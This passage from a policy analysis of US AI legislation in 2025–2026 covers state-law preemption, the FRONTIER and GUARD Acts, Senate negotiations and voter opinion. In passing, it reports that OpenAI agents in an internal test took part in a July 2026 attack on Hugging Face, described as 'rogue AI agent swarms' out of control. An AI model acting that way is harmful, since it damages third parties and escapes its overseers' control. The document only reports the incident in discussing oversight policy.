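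Butler suggested that Congress could provide consistency by adopting the strongest state protections nationwide. Courts would then resolve any direct contradictions, as they already do. Companies would have one demanding rule to learn, and states would have less reason to add their own. This would help with the cost of complying with different laws but not strict ones, and some of the industry's objections seem to be about strictness.

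### What Congress has offered in return

Since the moratorium failed, supporters of preemption have mostly offered federal rules in exchange. In March 2026, the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, who has spent years attacking technology companies, published a draft of her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The draft combines a section on preemption with much of Hawley's agenda, including its own versions of his job reports and testing program. The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" the same month, which suggests that it wanted lighter federal rules.

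The other main proposals are as follows:

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What it offers in return | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and a federal AI center | Became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting | Incident reports, audits and emergency orders | In House committee |
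| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | The above, with more reporting and checks on AI that improves AI | Outline published, but no bill text |
| Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune talks, September 2026 | Laws on certain catastrophic risks | Duty of care, government testing and power to block models | No agreement |

The 269-page June draft would have required large developers to write and carry out safety plans before releasing new models, and given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would write voluntary standards, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In exchange, the draft could have displaced three existing state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

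Critics thought this was a bad trade. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze and predicted that the technology industry would "weaponize" it in court, presumably by claiming that laws on other subjects were really about developing models.

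The FRONTIER Act answered some of these objections by listing the subjects states could not regulate. If Utah had passed HB 286 in the same form and the clause applied to it, the state would lose its safety plans and incident reports but keep its child protection plans. The whistleblowers' right to sue would probably survive too, since it isn't one of the three listed subjects. The House bill would remove the parts of Utah's law on frontier risk and leave most of the consumer protection, so a safety advocate would lose more than someone mainly concerned about children.

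In return, the commerce secretary would get the power to issue emergency orders, which no state has. A developer could request a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit is hard to reconcile with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give a similar power to the homeland security secretary.

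Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. It had 11 cosponsors from both parties by November 18, and by the end of that month attention had moved to a new version.

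On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an outline that replaced the federal ceiling on state AI rules with a floor that states could exceed. It would also make developers disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan might go ahead without him. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would also reject a ceiling and is drafting a bill that sets a floor for testing and auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

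Trahan's change protects stronger state laws but removes most of what the industry hoped to gain. A company operating nationwide would still have to check fifty states for stricter rules, and would also have to follow a new federal law. With at least 259 seats in the House, Democrats can pass such a bill without any Republican votes. In the Senate they will need at least four, and a Republican who supported the original bill because it would make the rules uniform has little reason to vote for the revision.

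The Senate negotiators began with a broader proposal. Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the commerce secretary could send auditors to check. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain dangers, such as the use of AI to design biological or nuclear weapons.

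That would be a reasonable exchange if the federal government could actually block models. No state is well equipped to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and the bill would leave states free to deal with most other harms. But if negotiators weakened the power to block models and kept the ban on state enforcement, the country could end up with less protection than before. Senators worried about this should make the ban take effect only when the federal testing program is running.

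The talks never produced a public text. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Cruz had already canceled a committee meeting on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on children's safety, and the remaining dispute was largely over who would run the safety tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns in early September, during what Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) describes as a disagreement over how far the bill should go. Her own framework would require developers to report loss of control over AI agents and failures of critical safeguards.

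Everett and Gold reported that by September 29 Cruz was "frustrated" that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In November he spoke of finding common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, when he will no longer chair the committee. The defense bill is moving faster, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes three AI measures approved for it in early December, all of which concern chips and chipmaking equipment.

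In 2027, Democrats will have more to lose from a federal ceiling on state AI laws. They will hold 30 governorships, and in November they won the attorney general's office in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. Many of those officials will want to write and enforce their own AI laws.

Yet preemption may also be the best thing Democrats can offer Trump. In September he suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules because existing powers were adequate, but he has spent a year trying to get rid of state AI laws and can't do it without Congress. Sanders, who plans to introduce several AI bills in 2027, thinks Trump can be persuaded on safety, telling NPR that the president "changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

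## What the bills achieved

By December 3, 2026, none of the AI bills from Hawley, Blumenthal and their colleagues had become law. Most bills never do, and one that fails can still be useful if it changes what other lawmakers or companies do. These bills might have achieved five things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

- Enactment: Congress passes the bill, alone or inside a larger act. The evidence is the text of a public law.
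- Progress through Congress: a committee approves the bill or one chamber passes it. The evidence is a recorded action.
- Blocking a rival: a measure that the sponsors oppose fails because of their bill. The evidence would be lawmakers who rejected the rival because they preferred the bill.
- Shaping other laws: other lawmakers borrow from the bill. The evidence would be distinctive wording that appeared in this bill first, or an admission by the borrower.
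- Changing company conduct: a company acts differently because it expects the bill to pass. The evidence would be internal documents, or similar changes at companies that had no other reason to make them.

Votes and public laws are easy to look up, but it is much harder to prove that a bill caused a rival proposal to fail or a company to change its product, because other people were usually pressing for the same result.

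### Enactment and the defense bill

Congress can pass a law about AI when the topic is narrow enough. LegisLetter's tracker page *S. 2938* lists as a related bill the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on May 19, 2025. Cruz led the bill, which covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. It doesn't regulate how companies build or test their models.

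Durbin's DEFIANCE Act has a similar subject and got further than the senators' other AI bills. The Senate passed it on January 13, 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), but the bill still needs a House vote before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

The other bills' last realistic chance of passing this year is to be attached to the annual defense bill. In late November the two chambers were still negotiating that bill's final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia expects Congress to settle the bill together with defense spending, as Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports. Government funding runs out on December 11, and the contest to lead the Senate Democrats had mostly paused the Senate's funding talks, according to Connecticut Public's *Blumenthal backs Schumer for majority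 leader, while Murphy misses vote* (2026).

The AI provisions that members want to add to the defense bill are about chips. Lau and colleagues name four bills the provisions might draw on, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions. The restrictions would partly serve the purpose of S. 321, Hawley's bill to separate American and Chinese AI development, but their wording would come from other members' bills. They would not provide for model testing, let victims sue or protect children.

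The table shows how far each bill had advanced and the clearest case of another proposal borrowing from it. A dash means there is no clear case.

| Bill | Furthest point in Congress | Clearest influence on another proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (2023) | Failed request for unanimous consent | – |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Referral to committee | – |
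| AI LEAD Act | Referral to committee | – |
| S. 2938 (testing) | Committee hearing, but no committee vote | Testing program in Blackburn's draft |
| GUARD Act | Committee approval | House companion |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Referral to committee | Job reports in Blackburn's draft |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Introduction | – |
| DEFIANCE Act | Senate passage | – |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduction | Abdul El-Sayed's AI framework |

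### Why the GUARD Act moved and S. 2938 did not

S. 2938 had little support on the Commerce Committee. In June 2026, LegisLetter listed two cosponsors, Blumenthal and Blackburn, and only Blackburn was among the committee's 28 members. She had become a cosponsor in March. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), she might have enough influence to get the bill considered because she chairs a subcommittee, but opposition from the AI industry might still stop it. Six months later, the sponsors were still asking for a vote. The Lobby News' tracker page *S. 2938* lists a hearing on the bill in the Homeland Security committee. This was probably Hawley's hearing of September 30, where Blumenthal promoted the bill. No committee vote followed.

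Hawley and Blumenthal, who both backed the GUARD Act, sat on the Judiciary Committee. At least three other committee members, Durbin, Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island and Katie Britt of Alabama, are among the 19 cosponsors listed in the U.S. Congress' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026).

It is tempting to conclude that a bill needs sponsors on the right committee. But the AI LEAD Act also went to Judiciary, where both of its sponsors sit, and it has no committee vote on record. The Kids Online Safety Act went to Commerce, where Blumenthal does not sit, and the committee approved it. The subject of a bill predicts its progress better than the committee does:

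| Committee | Bill focused on children | Bill with a broader subject |
|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | GUARD Act: approved | AI LEAD Act: no vote on record |
| Commerce | Kids Online Safety Act: approved | S. 2938: no vote on record |

Four bills are a small sample, and the Kids Online Safety Act had an advantage because the Senate had passed an earlier version in 2024. But the Commerce Committee advanced three other child safety proposals on the same day, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. S. 2938 seems unlikely to have done much better in the Judiciary Committee.

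One reason is that the sponsors of the children's bills could point to people who had already been harmed. Megan Garcia told the Judiciary Committee that chatbots had manipulated and groomed her son, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. Supporters of S. 2938 had no comparable witness when they introduced it in 2025. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave them a real example of AI agents out of control, but the victim was a company, and Congress had only a few working weeks left before the election.

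The committee approved the GUARD Act, but the full Senate did not vote on it. On the day of the committee's vote, Britt asked the leaders of both parties to move the bill quickly, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Hawley demanded that Thune bring it to the floor immediately and threatened to force a vote. But senators outside the leadership have few ways to do that beyond asking for unanimous consent or holding up other business until the leader gives in.

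The House companion, H.R. 8623, went to the Judiciary Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. As of June, wtfvote.us listed no further action.

### The letter of September 2026

In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. According to Solender, they argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any remaining doubt that agents could do serious damage, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

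This is a good argument for government testing, but a weaker one for S. 2938, which doesn't require developers to announce internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The timing was also bad, because the House was about to leave for six weeks and Johnson had signaled that it would do nothing on AI before then. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day President Trump wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax, and questioned why an industry's leaders would call for regulation that could bankrupt them. Hawley is similarly suspicious of AI executives, but he takes this as a reason for Congress to write strict rules without their help.

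Thune and Cruz were obstacles too, along with Trump and Johnson. Thune controlled the Senate's schedule and Cruz controlled the Commerce Committee's, and that month both were negotiating their own AI bill with Klobuchar. A vote on S. 2938 would have helped a rival to their bill. Their competing bill may explain the lack of a Senate vote better than Trump's post does, since Thune could have scheduled one whatever the president thought.

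### Blocking rival measures

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, the clearest defeat for a measure these senators opposed. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their data bill three weeks later, and S. 2938, the AI LEAD Act and the GUARD Act followed in the autumn. The senators can take credit for their votes, but those bills cannot have influenced the result.

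Blumenthal more plausibly held up the House's children's package, the KIDS Act. He and Blackburn refuse to support it because it leaves out the Kids Online Safety Act's duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps against specified harms to minors. Cantwell also criticized the House version as weaker, according to Biometric Update. Their opposition makes it hard for the package to get 60 votes in the Senate.

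This may count as an achievement, but it has left children without the protection of either the House package or the Senate bill, since neither has passed. The House package would also require parental controls for chatbots, which is less than the GUARD Act offers but more than federal law requires now. Blumenthal's refusal will look much wiser if the new Congress passes the stronger bill than if it passes nothing.

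### Borrowed provisions

The best evidence of borrowing is that the testing program in Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act has the same name as the one in S. 2938. She published the draft in March 2026, the month she became a cosponsor of Hawley's bill.

The Sanders-Casar ban has also had some influence. Crowell & Moring reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who will join the Senate from Michigan in January, built on it in his own framework. The framework would also ban recursive self-improvement and create an independent AI safety agency. Both his framework and Blackburn's draft are still only proposals.

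The FRONTIER Act and Utah's HB 286 use the same threshold as S. 2938, 10²⁶ operations, but this is weaker evidence that S. 2938 influenced them. President Biden's executive order on AI had already used that number in October 2023, so the sponsors of all three bills could have taken it from there.

California and New York both passed new chatbot laws in 2026, but the GUARD Act does not seem to have shaped California's. Adam's Law, signed on September 10, builds on the state's own 2025 law, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Landmark Online Child Safety Package*. The new law lets children use companion chatbots if the company assesses the risks beforehand, has a crisis protocol and turns on parental controls by default. It also creates a private right to sue. The GUARD Act, by contrast, bans minors from using companion chatbots and gives their families no right to sue.

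New York's October law takes its approach to age checks from the state's rules on addictive social media feeds, according to The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. New York may even have influenced the Senate, rather than the reverse. The state's first law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". The amended GUARD Act of April 2026 also refers to a sustained relationship in its definition, but the version Hawley introduced did not.

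Two similar definitions don't prove that anyone copied, since the committee's staff could have thought of that phrase independently. But similar words appeared in New York before they appeared in the GUARD Act, which counts against the idea that the states copied the Act.

### Who changed the companies' conduct?

Meta is the clearest example of how hard it is to credit a bill for a company's behavior. In August 2026 it agreed to a settlement with the states worth up to about $17 billion. Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* reports that Meta would restrict minors' use of its platforms, protect them better from harmful content and expand parental controls. A court still has to approve the settlement. The Kids Online Safety Act, which the Commerce Committee approved the same month, has similar aims.

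The states' legal action is the better explanation for Meta's changes. The states could pursue Meta whether or not Congress acted, while the bill would impose no duties until it became law. The bill might still have contributed if Meta hoped that a settlement would make legislation seem unnecessary. The settlement has not persuaded the states of that. On November 3, attorneys general from 45 states and territories urged Congress to pass the Senate version because they wanted protections beyond those in the settlement.

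One way to separate the two causes is to look at platforms that the bill would cover but the states had not sued. If those platforms made similar changes at about the same time, the threat of legislation would deserve more of the credit, although public pressure could also explain the changes. If only Meta changed, the states would deserve most of the credit.

Character.AI would be an even harder case because it faced several pressures at once. When Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, Garcia had been suing the company for a year, New York's first companion law was about to take effect, and California had passed its own that year. If Character.AI restricted minors' chats that autumn, the timing alone would not show which of these pressures led to the change. The bill's supporters would need evidence such as an internal memo that named the bill, or the removal of a feature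 that the bill would have banned but that state laws and lawsuits were unlikely to stop.

Congress can also put pressure on companies without passing a law, as with Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI. In July, seven weeks before Hawley's letter, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, so the inquiry cannot have caused that disclosure. To judge the inquiry's effect, one would need to know what OpenAI gave Hawley that it had not already made public.

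### What voters wanted

In an NBC exit poll for the November 2026 elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in choosing a candidate for Congress. Hickok and Rotenberg add that 76 percent opposed building a new data center in their community, and that voters favored restrictions in 46 of 47 local ballot measures.

The exit poll combined AI with data centers, so a voter worried about her electricity bill would have given the same answer as one worried about rogue agents. The ballot measures suggest that a good part of the 56 percent reflects local opposition to data centers, which S. 2938 and the GUARD Act would not address.

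The Pew Research Center asks more generally whether people are more concerned or more excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, the year of the first Hawley-Blumenthal hearings. It was again 52 percent in June 2026, when 9 percent were more excited. Opinion has changed more among people aged 18 to 34, where the share who were more concerned rose from 40 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026, according to Hickok and Rotenberg.

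Hickok and Rotenberg also write that Democrats and Republicans share these concerns. They point out that many states have passed AI laws with support from both parties, which is reasonable evidence, but they don't break down the poll results by party. The breakdown matters because Republican senators care most about Republican voters. If the parties were equally large, a total of 56 percent could mean 56 percent of each party, or 76 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans. A Republican who voted against an AI bill would worry only in the first case.

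Polls like these also can't show how many votes an issue changed. If 56 out of 100 voters call AI and data centers a major factor, but 50 of those 56 would have chosen the same candidate anyway because of party loyalty or the cost of living, the issue changed at most six votes. Some of those six might have gone in opposite directions, because a voter who wants less regulation so that America can beat China may also call AI a major factor.

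The polls also do not show what voters think of any particular bill. Someone can be very worried about AI without having an opinion on whether the Energy Department should test it. The election gave senators a reason to be seen acting on AI, but they could satisfy many worried voters with a bill on data centers and electricity prices.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Hawley told Fox News that the GUARD Act had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". If he is right, the campaign failed in committee, where nobody voted against the bill. It may have been more effective afterward, because lobbyists can keep a bill off the floor by persuading only the majority leader.

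Thune's limited floor time and the several competing chatbot bills could also explain the delay. Showing that lobbying caused it would require evidence of which companies lobbied on the bill and whether Thune changed his plans as a result. Disclosure filings can help identify the companies, but they rarely show whether lobbying changed a senator's plans.

Campaign money is even harder to interpret. A company may give to a senator to change his vote, or because he already agrees with it. The best evidence of influence would be a senator who supported a bill, received the money and then changed his position without another obvious reason. A total for the whole industry would show how much companies cared about the elections, but not whether their money changed any senator's position.

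The companies seem to think the new majority matters. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia sought Democratic lobbyists and outside lawyers before its chief executive was due to testify to Congress in December.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, so Johnson will lose control of the House schedule, probably to Jeffries. That removes one of the main obstacles to a vote on AI, though Jeffries will have rival Democratic proposals to choose from.

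On December 1, Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer of New York as majority leader over Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not taken a position on that committee. When he last led a majority, in 2023, he organized nine closed-door forums on AI, which produced a report that emphasized funding. Hickok and Rotenberg think this secrecy helped defeat the AI bills of that period, because neither the press nor the public understood why Congress needed to act.

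Public hearings are better than private ones, but Hawley and Blumenthal held public hearings that same year, with famous witnesses and plenty of press coverage, and their bills stalled too. After the hearings, a leader still has to give the bills time on the floor.

Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship, and with it the power to call hearings such as the one on rogue agents. His vote may become more valuable, because Democrats will need at least four Republicans to end debate on most bills. He could use that leverage to protect the right to sue if Democrats considered giving it up to win other Republican votes. He would have less influence over a bill that attracted four other Republicans.

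Blumenthal may gain more than any other sponsor. He could chair both the Veterans' Affairs Committee and the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, according to WSHU's *Democratic victories in House, Senate mean new leadership roles for CT lawmakers* (2026). Most Senate committees need the senior minority member's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena. Under current rules, the chair of the investigations subcommittee can issue one alone after notifying its senior minority member, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*.

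Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify in September, but a subpoena from Blumenthal would be much harder to refuse. Blumenthal could also demand the internal communications that Hawley requested from OpenAI. An investigation would not need 60 votes or the president's signature, so it could well produce results before any of the bills do.

Blumenthal also supports changing the filibuster, the rule behind the 60-vote requirement. He told Connecticut Public that the Senate should drastically modify it or abolish it for certain votes, such as those on voting rights and reproductive rights. If the change covered only those subjects, the AI bills would still need 60 votes.

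The bills will start again from committee referral, but some will go to committees with friendlier chairs. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) expects Whitehouse, a cosponsor of the GUARD Act, to chair Judiciary and Cantwell to chair Commerce. Cantwell would replace Cruz as chair of the committee that held S. 2938, although she has her own AI framework and may prefer to start with that.

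The AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor because Durbin is retiring. Murphy, who joined Hawley in sponsoring the bill on hacking by AI agents, has been recovering from a stroke, but WSHU expects him to recover fully and return to Congress. Crowell & Moring lists the hacking bill among those that could shape the new Congress's work on cybersecurity.

The GUARD Act has the clearest route to 60 votes. Seven Republicans, including Hawley, sponsored it. If all 56 Democrats voted to end debate, four of those seven would be enough, provided they were still in the Senate. S. 2938 had only two Republican sponsors, Hawley and Blackburn, so it would need at least two more Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it.

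President Trump could still veto either bill. If every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. An override is conceivable for a child-protection bill, since the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in 2024. S. 2938 would probably become law only if Trump changed his mind.
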